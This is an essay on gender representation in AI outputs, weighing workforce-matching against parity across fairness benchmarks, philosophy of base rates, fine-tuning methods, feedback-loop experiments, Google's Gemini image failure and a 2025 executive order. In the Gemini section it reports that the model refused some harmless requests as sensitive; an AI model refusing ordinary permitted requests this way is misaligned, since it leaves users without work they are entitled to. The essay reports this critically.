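A visible target can still be a bad one, and the tool doesn't prevent that. Evaluators may also be tempted to look at the results first and then declare whichever purpose makes the results look best or worst. Zheng and colleagues concede that their method can't prevent this, although publishing the purpose at least lets readers challenge it. Mehner, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output*, sensibly suggest stating the theory of justice first, deriving the desired behaviour from it, and only then writing the prompts.

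A bigger problem is that most prompts don't state a purpose. When Nizam and Davis's tool can't find reliable statistics, it defaults to equal shares unless the user has specified something else. So "let the purpose decide" is a rule for choosing between the other answers, and it needs one of them as a default when the purpose is unstated.

### Five requests

The table applies each answer to the same five requests. It assumes that 90% of the real nurses are women.

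| Request | Match the workforce | Aim for parity | Leave open or ask | Let the purpose decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of US engineers are women? | 16% | 50%, if applied blindly | Ask which year, if it matters | 16% |
| Simulate a survey of 1,000 nurses | 900 women | 500 women | Ask which nurses | 900 women, or 500 with weighting |
| Bedtime story about a doctor | A woman 46% of the time | A woman 50% of the time | Ask, or avoid pronouns | No fixed share |
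| Translation that must call an engineer "he" or "she" | "She" 16% of the time | "She" 50% of the time | Not available | Depends on which errors matter |
| Portrait of soldiers in a historical army | That army's share, often near zero | Half women | Ask if the user wants history or fantasy | That army's share, if the user wants history |

Letting the purpose decide gives sensible answers in every case, but this is a weaker point in its favor than it seems, because the approach allows choosing the best answer from any other column. Parity does worst on the factual question, but few of its supporters would apply it there, since their argument is about people whose gender is unspecified and the factual question isn't about such a person.

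Even when the survey's final result should represent the workforce, the generated people don't have to match its gender split. Suppose 90% of nurses are women, and 60% of female nurses and 40% of male nurses support a new shift system. Overall support is then 58%. A panel of 500 women and 500 men would show 50% support, but a researcher who knows the real gender split can weight the answers to recover the 58%. The researcher also has 500 men to analyse, instead of the 100 in a panel that matched the workforce. Pollsters deliberately oversample small groups for this reason. A model that always chose the majority gender would produce a panel of 1,000 women. The result, 60%, would be close to the right total, but the panel would contain no information about male nurses.

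For the doctor, matching the real share and aiming for parity give results only four percentage points apart. An evaluator would need about 600 stories to get the margin of error down to that size, and a parent who asks for one story couldn't detect the difference. The choice matters much more for engineers. If the purpose is partly to show a child what is possible, Munton's argument for departing from the base rate applies.

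The translation is different because the sentence refers to a real person, so there is a right answer about the person's gender, and the occupation is evidence about it. The next table extends the earlier example of 1,000 engineers, 160 of them women.

| Policy | Total errors | Women given "he" | Men given "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 160 | 100% | 0% |
| "She" 16% of the time | 269 | 84% | 16% |
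| "She" 50% of the time | 500 | 50% | 50% |

Always writing "he" makes fewer errors than matching the real share, and parity spreads the errors more evenly between women and men. Matching is best only if the aim is for the translated text as a whole to contain the right proportion of women, which is an odd aim if most of the people it presents as women are men.

For the historical army, the difficulty in matching the real share is choosing the right base rate. Present-day figures would put women into armies that had almost none. Ignoring history leads to mistakes like the racially diverse Nazi soldiers that Google's Gemini generated in 2024.

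### Tests that leave the standard unstated

Wang and colleagues sort fairness tests by whether the prompt establishes what a good answer is. Descriptive tests concern the world as it is and have reasonably objective answers. Normative tests concern how things should be, and their answers depend on values that the evaluator can state, such as that a lender should treat equally qualified women and men alike. Correlation tests, such as Kirk and colleagues' sentence completions, measure an association without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

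Most of the gender tests with unspecified prompts are correlation tests, which is why people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether a model is biased. The prompt "Write a story about an engineer" is neither descriptive, like "What share of engineers are women?", nor normative, like "Should employers try harder to recruit women engineers?"

Wang and colleagues then reviewed 37 papers that had introduced fairness benchmarks for language models by July 2024. Some benchmarks had more than one part, making 40 parts in all.

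| What counts as fair | Descriptive | Normative | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating groups the same | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| Recognising differences between groups | 0 | 3 | 4 |

One further descriptive part was too ambiguous to place in either row. Correlation tests made up 23 of the 40 parts, so more than half didn't state the aim in the prompt. Most of these tests penalised any difference between groups, but four didn't, including Kirk and colleagues' comparison with US employment. No benchmark in the review tested whether a model could recognise which groups are underrepresented in which jobs, although that is a factual question.

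Wang and colleagues wrote such a test, along with seven others on subjects such as law, religion and cultural appropriation. Each has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. They use two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / 1,000

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where there should be none)

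Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly distinguishes between them in 200 of the second 1,000. It scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness, because 600 of the 800 distinctions it made were correct. A model that always answers that the groups are equal scores zero for difference awareness, though it would look perfectly fair on many older benchmarks.

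The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Prompts that asked models to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither gender was after being asked to avoid bias. The models are now old, and the scores combine gender with race, religion and other attributes, so the results are a poor guide to how current models handle gender. They do show that an instruction meant to make stories fairer can make factual answers less accurate.

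The classification shows where a standard is missing but doesn't supply one. Wang and colleagues decline to write a correlation test because they consider the task underspecified, though they acknowledge that such tasks, including storytelling, come up in real use. Evaluators can't avoid the problem by asking only clearer questions, because users will still ask for stories about engineers.

### Does accuracy conflict with variety?

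*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests facts and fairness with separate questions. It uses 19 US statistics, such as unemployment and life expectancy, none of which is the gender split of an occupation. An objective query asks which group has the highest or lowest value. A subjective query describes a situation, such as a security guard judging which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted, and gives each person a random name, age, gender and race. The researchers want answers to the objective queries to be accurate and answers to the subjective ones not to depend on people's group.

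They score accuracy as the share of correct answers. For variety they use entropy, which again runs from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (an even spread). They then prove that the two scores limit each other. If a model answers a question with k options correctly a share a of the time, its entropy can be at most

g(a) = [−a log a − (1 − a) log ((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

The bound is calculated by spreading the wrong answers as evenly as possible over the remaining k − 1 options. At 90% accuracy, it caps the entropy score at about 0.47 with two options and about 0.31 with four. At 100% accuracy the cap is zero, because the model always gives the same answer. The cap also holds for averages over several two-option questions, but a model may be unable to reach it if its accuracy varies between questions. For example, a model that gets half of the questions right every time and the other half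 right 80% of the time has 90% accuracy but an average entropy of 0.36.

The proof is correct, but it applies to accuracy and entropy on the same questions. Varied answers aren't useful for a factual question such as whether women or men live longer. Most of the conflict disappears when objective and subjective queries are treated separately. GPT-4o answered 95.56% of the objective gender questions correctly, which would cap its entropy on them at about 0.26, but its gender entropy on the basic subjective scenarios was 0.97. The other five language models showed the same pattern. Similarly, it is consistent for a model to report that 16% of American engineers are women and to write stories in which half the engineers are women.

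Image generators did not show this separation. Their accuracy on the objective gender questions was 49% to 58%, about the same as guessing, though a portrait is not a natural way to answer a question about unemployment.

The overall fairness score is also less reliable than the entropy score. It combines entropy, E, with a measure, K, of whether the model gives the same gender split when asked for the highest and the lowest value:

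fairness = E + K − E × K

A generator that drew only men would have E = 0 and K = 1, and so a perfect fairness score. Midjourney scored 0.99 for gender fairness on the subjective prompts, but its average entropy was 0.74, the value that a constant 79-to-21 split would produce. A high score therefore doesn't rule out the kind of overall shift that studies of occupations test for.

Part of the conflict remains. In some versions of the subjective scenarios, the researchers told the model which gender had the highest and lowest value of the statistic. GPT-4o's choices then agreed with the statistic 64% of the time, up from 54%, and its entropy fell to 0.84. Huang and colleagues count this as a cognitive error. But many of the scenarios ask who is *most likely* to do something, and a group statistic can be relevant to that question. By labelling the question subjective, the researchers have already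 decided that the model should not use the statistic. That may well be right for a security guard, but it needs a moral argument, which the trade-off formula doesn't provide.

### Gendler's dilemma

Philosophers have argued about this remaining conflict for some time. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, describes a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995. A woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member, and nearly all of its attendants were Black men. Her guess that he was an attendant fitted the base rate, but it was wrong and insulting. She had also overlooked better evidence, since the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't.

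Gendler argues that people who live in a society structured by race but reject its racial stereotypes face a dilemma. They either fail to take in the relevant base rates and reason badly whenever those rates matter, or take them in and have to use mental effort to control automatic associations they don't endorse. Gendler concludes that such a society appears to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable", and says the argument also applies to any other widespread way of categorising people that a person disavows.

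People sometimes choose to ignore the base rate. Gendler cites experiments on insurance premiums by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Most participants accepted higher prices for riskier neighbourhoods, but rejected them once they learned that the risk was correlated with race.

The dilemma arises only when there is a real person whose gender someone could get right or wrong. It applies to the engineer in the translated sentence but not to the doctor in a bedtime story, because a writer who makes that doctor a woman isn't estimating anyone's gender.

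*Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* (Babic and Johnson King, 2019) gives an example in which a reliable study of 500 women and 500 men who work at universities finds that 30% of the women are faculty and 70% are administrative assistants, with the proportions reversed for men. Someone who has read the study meets Mary, who is about to start work at a similar university but doesn't mention her job. On Gendler's view, rationality seems to require this person to estimate a 70% chance that Mary will be an assistant, while morality counts against doing so.

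Babic and Johnson King reply that rationality requires no particular estimate. In Bayesian reasoning, an estimate depends on a starting opinion as well as on the data, and they argue that people should consider the costs of error, including the moral ones, when they form and revise such opinions. They represent a starting opinion as a number of imagined encounters, which are added to the observed ones:

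chance of faculty = (imagined faculty + observed faculty) / (all imagined + all observed)

If the reader starts with one imagined woman in each job, the estimate for Mary is (1 + 150) / (2 + 500), or 30%. To keep it at 45%, the reader would have to start with 1,500 imagined women, half of them faculty. On this arithmetic, the reply leaves plenty of freedom when data are scarce, much less after a study of 500 women, and hardly any after a national labour survey. It is more convincing as a defence of caution about small samples than as a general reason to set base rates aside.

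Other replies, several of which Babic and Johnson King list, find fault with the inference from the statistic to Mary. Munton warns that people may treat a statistic as more general than it is. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes the related point, about loan defaults, that a group's base rate may not apply to an individual until someone has justified the choice of group. Gardiner objects to moving from "probably an assistant" to "an assistant". Moss argues that people must first rule out the alternatives, and Basu that they need more evidence when the moral stakes are high. The last three replies are compatible with a 70% estimate, because they object only to believing outright that Mary is an assistant.

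Others deny that knowing the statistics must lead to biased behaviour. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people don't activate everything they have stored, and can arrange their surroundings to keep unwanted associations inactive. Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, and Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, also resist the dilemma. Madva's summary of that chapter, *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, adds that erasing people's knowledge of stereotypes wouldn't solve the problem, because they need it to recognise when someone is being wronged. A language model also needs this knowledge to check a job advert for stereotypes.

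The distinction between an estimate and a flat belief is the most useful part of this debate for translation systems. A system can store the fact that 84% of American engineers are men and still show both "he" and "she" when the original doesn't specify gender. If the format allows only one pronoun, the system has to turn the estimate into an assertion about a real person.

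## What happens when labour statistics become the target

A developer who decides that 16% of a model's invented engineers should be women can add instructions or examples to the prompt, or train the model further with the labour figures as the goal. Either change could also affect what people who see the outputs believe about who does the job.

### Labour data in the prompt

Gorti, Chadha and Gaur (*Unboxing Occupational Bias*, 2024) aimed to use US labour data to reduce bias in language models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, such as whether teacher, lawyer or model would be the best job for a white Jewish woman, with "cannot determine" as a fourth option. They then included as many as 32 examples in the prompt, each with a corrected version. One example describes a white Christian woman working as a teacher, and its corrected version is of the form "My neighbor works as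 a teacher". They report that 32 examples cut the models' bias scores by 65% on average.

The examples contain no labour statistics. The researchers used BLS data to help choose which stereotypes to include, but an example about a neighbour who teaches gives a model no information about the share of women among teachers.

The score doesn't use labour statistics either. Gorti and colleagues took it from BBQ, a benchmark that treats "unknown" as the correct answer to an ambiguous question. A model can therefore get a perfect score of 0 by answering "cannot determine" every time, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did before it was given any examples. A model that instead assigned women to jobs in exactly the proportions of the US workforce would have an accuracy of zero. If 70 of its 100 answers fit a stereotype, BBQ's formula would give it a worse bias score of 0.40.

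The published scores are also hard to trust. BBQ's formula can't give a result above 1, but the paper lists 1.28 for Llama 3.1 and 1.07 for GPT-Neo. This is probably because the paper divides the number of stereotyped answers by the number of "cannot determine" answers, while BBQ divides it by the number of all other answers. GPT-4o Mini reportedly chose "cannot determine" 90% of the time when given no examples. Under BBQ's formula, its score could then be at most 0.10, but the paper lists 0.93.

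A separate part of the paper does use labour figures. It compares the percentage of women to whom a model gives a job with the percentage of that job's real workers who are women. If the paper describes this comparison correctly, the comparison mixes up two probabilities. In the imaginary workforce from earlier, 9% of women were nurses and 90% of nurses were women, so a model that correctly made 9% of women nurses would appear to fall 81 points short.

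### Training towards a chosen share

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) trained models towards labour figures in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. In their method, the model first draws one of two special tokens, one for a woman and one for a man, at random with weighted odds. It then writes an answer to fit the token.

One part of the training moves the model's probabilities for the two tokens towards the target by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Bas used the same divergence, but with the target and the model's probabilities in the opposite order.

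Women are 21% of US software developers. If the model gives the token for a woman a probability of 8%, the distance is 0.08. It falls to zero only when the probability reaches 21%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Always choosing men is therefore the worst policy under this objective, although it is the best way to guess the gender of one developer at a time. The other part of the training rewards answers that fit the token and penalises those that contradict it.

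The researchers tested four small open models on 39 US and UK occupations. They trained each model once towards real workforce shares and once towards parity, and also tried simpler methods. The table shows the average gap between women's share of the outputs and the target for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers asked it directly for the gender of a US worker.

| Method | Gap when the target is the workforce share | Gap when the target is parity |
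|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 13 points | 31 points |
| Target stated in the prompt | 23 points | 41 points |
| Training on examples in the target proportions | 25 points | 5 points |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 18 points | 50 points |
| Weighted token | 9 points | 6 points |

Stating the target in the prompt made both gaps larger. A model that handles each request separately has no record of how many women it produced in the other 99 runs, so an instruction about percentages is hard to follow. The standard form of preference training did worst on parity because it pushes a model towards a single best answer. Its 50-point gap means that the model gave every worker in a job the same gender.

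The weighted token also worked on jobs not used in the training. After training only on UK occupations, Qwen2.5-7B was 8 points from the real shares for US occupations. The model may already have contained rough information about how many women did those jobs, and the training may have led it to use that information. But for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap from US workforce shares barely changed, from 15.9 points to 15.8.

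In stories about a day in a worker's life, the method made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-7B was 26 points from the US workforce shares and 38 from parity, the same as with no adjustment. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between jobs and gender are harder to override in longer texts.

A developer could get round this by sampling each character's gender outside the model and stating it in the prompt, as Nizam and Davis's tool does. Models usually follow a stated gender, so the developer could then easily control the share of women. But the model's associations could still shape everything else about the character.

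### The right share in the junior roles

Suppose women hold 15% of senior engineering posts and about 17% of junior ones in the workforce, and a training company asks a model for stories about 100 engineers, 40 senior and 60 junior.

| | Women among 40 senior engineers | Women among 60 junior engineers | Women overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the workforce | 6 | 10 | 16% |
| In the model's stories | 1 | 15 | 16% |

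The model matches the workforce share exactly, so it would get a perfect score on any metric that uses only this share. But only 6% of the women in its stories are senior, compared with 46% of the men. In the workforce, the figures would be about 38% and 40%.

Real models have shown a milder version of this pattern. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports that ChatGPT made women younger and less experienced than men in the résumés it wrote, although US census data show no systematic age difference between them in the workforce. Walsh, in a University of California, Berkeley article, puts the age gap at 1.6 years. ChatGPT also rated older men more highly than women for the same positions.

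Pictures can also portray men and women in the same job differently. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked people to rate pictures that Google returned for various jobs. Raters found pictures of a job's majority gender more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. Many of the female construction workers, for example, were sexualised caricatures. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the raters' own stereotypes.

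A developer could add targets for seniority, age, competence and so on. Each would need its own base rate, and the statistics become scarcer as the categories become narrower. Some traits, such as how professional a construction worker looks, have no suitable base rate because labour statistics don't record them.

### The feedback argument

Jiang and colleagues warn that copying real distributions can reinforce existing inequities. The argument for this is a loop with four links:

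- Past exclusion keeps women out of a job, and labour statistics record the result.
- A model repeats the recorded share in its outputs.
- People who see the outputs adjust their beliefs about who does the job.
- Those beliefs influence who enters the job and what people publish, so later statistics and training data contain the same imbalance.

Even if every link in the loop holds, the loop would not worsen the imbalance if a model's outputs matched the workforce. Suppose 16% of engineers are women, and each turn of the loop moves that share a tenth of the way towards the share in the outputs. Matching outputs would leave it at 16%. Outputs with 5% women would lower it to 14.9%, and outputs with equal numbers of women and men would raise it to 19.4%. Through this loop, matching would therefore preserve an imbalance, or slow its decline if the statistics are out of date, and only exaggeration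 would increase it. The one-tenth is an invented figure, and the case for worrying depends heavily on its real size.

The claim about past exclusion is the least controversial. Kay and colleagues cite research finding that stereotypes about gender and parenthood limited women's careers, and that people's beliefs about their own abilities influenced the careers they chose. A barrier can also affect the statistics long after it has gone, because the make-up of a workforce changes slowly.

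How closely outputs match labour statistics depends on the medium. In English stories, recent language models often give women a larger share of jobs than they hold in the workforce, so for many jobs these stories would push against existing beliefs about who does the work. The argument that outputs reinforce those beliefs fits pictures better. In 2013, Kay and colleagues compared Google's top 100 image results for 45 occupations with BLS data. A job with equal numbers of women and men would have had about 45% women in its pictures. The pictures also seemed to exaggerate each job's majority gender, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

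*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with pictures from 2020 and 685 occupations. On average, men were about 54% of workers in these occupations and 58% of the people in the pictures. The paper also found a smaller male skew in news text than in pictures, but that comparison is rougher because it measured gender in text by how closely words for a job and words for a gender occurred together, rather than as a share of people.

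### What viewers learn from pictures

Kay and colleagues tested whether search results change people's beliefs. They asked participants what percentage of the workers in various US jobs were women. Two weeks later, the same people saw eight pictures for a job, with a gender balance that the researchers had manipulated, and estimated the percentage again. The results fit the equation

new estimate = 7.4 + 0.070 × women in the pictures + 0.803 × old estimate

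where all the quantities are percentages. The paper summarises the effect as a shift of about 7%, which is easy to misread. Seven percentage points is the difference between seeing only men and seeing only women. Changing the pictures from 16% to 50% women would raise the estimate by only 2.4 points. Participants gave their new estimates immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up with repetition.

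Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans search Google. Two groups looked up 22 occupations per person, one in pictures and the other in news text, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men. The picture group's ratings were further from zero than the other two groups', by 0.06 on average. For the occupation "model", the average rating was −0.62 after picture searches and −0.32 after text searches.

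These ratings measure associations, which can change even if people's estimates of how many women do the job stay the same. Participants also chose which pictures to upload, so what they looked at partly reflected their existing beliefs. A test of faster, less deliberate associations gave weaker results. People who had searched for pictures showed more bias than the control group, including three days later, but the difference from the text group was not statistically significant.

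Both of those experiments used search results, but Glickman and Sharot (2024) used AI-generated pictures in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants repeatedly chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six people, always a woman and a man from each of three racial groups. They then saw the AI pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and made the same kind of choice again.

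After seeing the pictures, participants chose the White man 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell slightly, from 28% to 27%. Across all racial groups, men's share of choices rose from 54% to 58% among participants who saw the pictures. Men are only 44% of US financial managers, so the pictures moved participants' choices further from the actual makeup of the workforce. The experiment is good evidence of a short-term effect, and a follow-up replicated it, but choosing the most likely manager from six faces is not the same as estimating how many managers are men.

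None of these three experiments compared the long-term effects of matching and balanced outputs, which is the comparison most needed to support the feedback argument. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, with feedback from an algorithm. When the algorithm was accurate, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. If people learn about jobs in the same way, outputs that match the workforce would make their beliefs about it more accurate. That would help anyone who wants to know the makeup of the present workforce, even if it did nothing to change that makeup.

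### From beliefs to later data

People's beliefs about who does a job could return to the training data through the pictures they choose to publish. Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick one of eight search results to illustrate a job in a business presentation. Participants preferred pictures of the job's majority gender, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional or attractive the person looked. The researchers estimated that, for a job that is 84% male, the odds of being chosen were about one and a half times as high for a picture of a man as for a comparable picture of a woman. If users choose among AI-generated pictures in the same way, the pictures they put online will be more skewed than the set the model generated.

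A developer who tries to please users could produce a similar effect. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 US participants about the gender split in six groups, including CEOs, nurses and thieves. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one group, ranging from no women to ten, and judged which gender split was appropriate. The average answer was close to the split participants believed was real, and differed significantly from parity in all six groups. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, it was slightly closer to parity than what participants believed.

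Participants may have anchored on the estimates they gave earlier in the session, although the researchers mixed in nine unrelated questions to prevent this. The result also supports matching pictures to people's beliefs more directly than matching them to labour data. On average, participants thought 80% of CEOs were men, while in BLS figures men were 67% to 69% of chief executives. If AI pictures influence what people believe, and developers then adjust the pictures to suit those beliefs, the pictures and beliefs could reinforce each other regardless of the actual makeup of the workforce.

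Glickman and Sharot showed more of the loop, though in a task unrelated to gender. People judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people called 53% of them sad. An image classifier trained on their answers called 65% of new sets sad. A new group of people began without this bias, calling 50% of the sets sad. They called 56% sad on average while working with the classifier, and 61% by the final block. The bias did not grow this way when people learned from other people's answers instead.

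The classifier amplified the bias most when it had little else to learn from. When the researchers gave it correct labels with a three-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced that bias, but when they gave it random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. This is the same effect as guessing the majority gender for every worker in a job. A prompt that leaves gender out may be especially prone to it, because it gives the model only the job title.

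Even this experiment did not complete the feedback loop, because it stopped before another classifier could learn from the second group's answers. Models can also learn from each other's outputs without any human audience, and the resulting drift need not favour men. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) studies a loop in which AI systems alternately generated and described pictures of people expressing emotions. In a small test, most of the people pictured looked young and female, and the larger experiments drifted in the same direction. The pictures were not of workers, so the result doesn't show how pictures of engineers would change.

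These studies provide the least support for the idea that changes in belief affect the labour market. *Age and gender distortion* comes closest, with an experiment in which 459 people searched for pictures of occupations. The searches strengthened age-related gender bias in their beliefs and hiring preferences. But the experiment did not measure actual job offers, and none of the experiments followed people long enough to see whether AI outputs affected the careers they entered. A small shift in belief across many users could plausibly change some decisions, but it is equally possible that family, school and pay matter so much more that the effect would be too small to measure.

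### When balance misleads

Giving up labour statistics as the target doesn't remove the risk of misleading people. If a company whose engineers are 10% women fills its recruitment brochure with AI-generated pictures in which half the engineers are women, an applicant could reasonably conclude that the company no longer has a gender imbalance. The effect on beliefs may be small, but the feedback argument, that pictures with 16% women can lead people to think engineering is a man's job, relies on the same effect.

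Google's failure with its Gemini image generator shows what can happen when a developer promotes variety without a good rule for when to apply it. In February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the decision in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see "a range of people", but that a request for a particular kind of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture.

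Raghavan said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. This led to inaccurate historical pictures, such as the racially diverse Nazi soldiers. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the responses had "shown bias" and were unacceptable. Bias is usually measured as distance from equal shares, so a more varied set of soldiers would have counted as less biased. Pichai's description makes sense only if bias is measured against the historical army or the user's request.

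The failure doesn't show that variety was wrong for the dog walker, and Raghavan defended it for such requests. Google's mistake, by this account, was to apply one policy to requests that needed different ones. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) calls the accuracy that can be lost to diversity instructions a "factuality tax", and proposes adding facts to those instructions. For a picture of the American Founding Fathers, the relevant fact would be that they were all men. Such a system would still need to recognise which requests are historical. It would also need another rule for requests such as "an engineer", where facts about the workforce are available but the user may not want the picture to reflect them.

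A model can also miss the target it is given. When asked for balance, GPT-5.1 put more women in roles that people associate with men. A developer doesn't have to choose one gender split for everything, since *FACT-OR-FAIR* found that language models could answer factual questions accurately and still vary the people they chose in hypothetical situations.

### Standards without a number

The US government has since made representation in AI outputs a factor in federal purchasing. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer requests for factual information or analysis truthfully and prioritise historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological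 judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order lists the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it objects to. Its example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Gemini.

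The order clearly requires models to answer factual questions accurately, and a model that says half of American engineers are women is wrong. The truth-seeking principle doesn't obviously apply to a story about an invented engineer, because the user hasn't asked for information. The objection to manipulation remains, but it makes sense only if there is an unmanipulated share to compare with, and the order doesn't specify one.

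| Possible meaning of "unmanipulated" | What it would imply for invented engineers |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs before any adjustment for gender | Training towards the workforce share is manipulation too |
| The split in the training data | The share depends on which texts or pictures the developer collected |
| The workforce share | A model that makes half of its engineers women needs correcting |

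Labour statistics are facts, but using them as the standard for invented people is a choice, and like choosing parity, it changes how often women appear. A supporter of the workforce reading could argue that only parity needs a political justification because it is an ideal, but that argument overlooks the choice of standard.

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance on many of the details. The guidance had to avoid being too detailed and let companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company could arguably comply by publishing whatever gender split it aims for. The guidance also had to set out what agencies should consider before applying the principles to AI models other than language models. These include image models, which the order's own example of altered historical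 figures concerns.

Neither the order nor Google's account of the Gemini failure specifies a reference distribution. "A range of people" and "neutral" could each describe a set of engineers with 16% women or one with 50%. Jiang and colleagues' training method requires a figure for every job, so a developer using it to follow either text would have to supply those figures.
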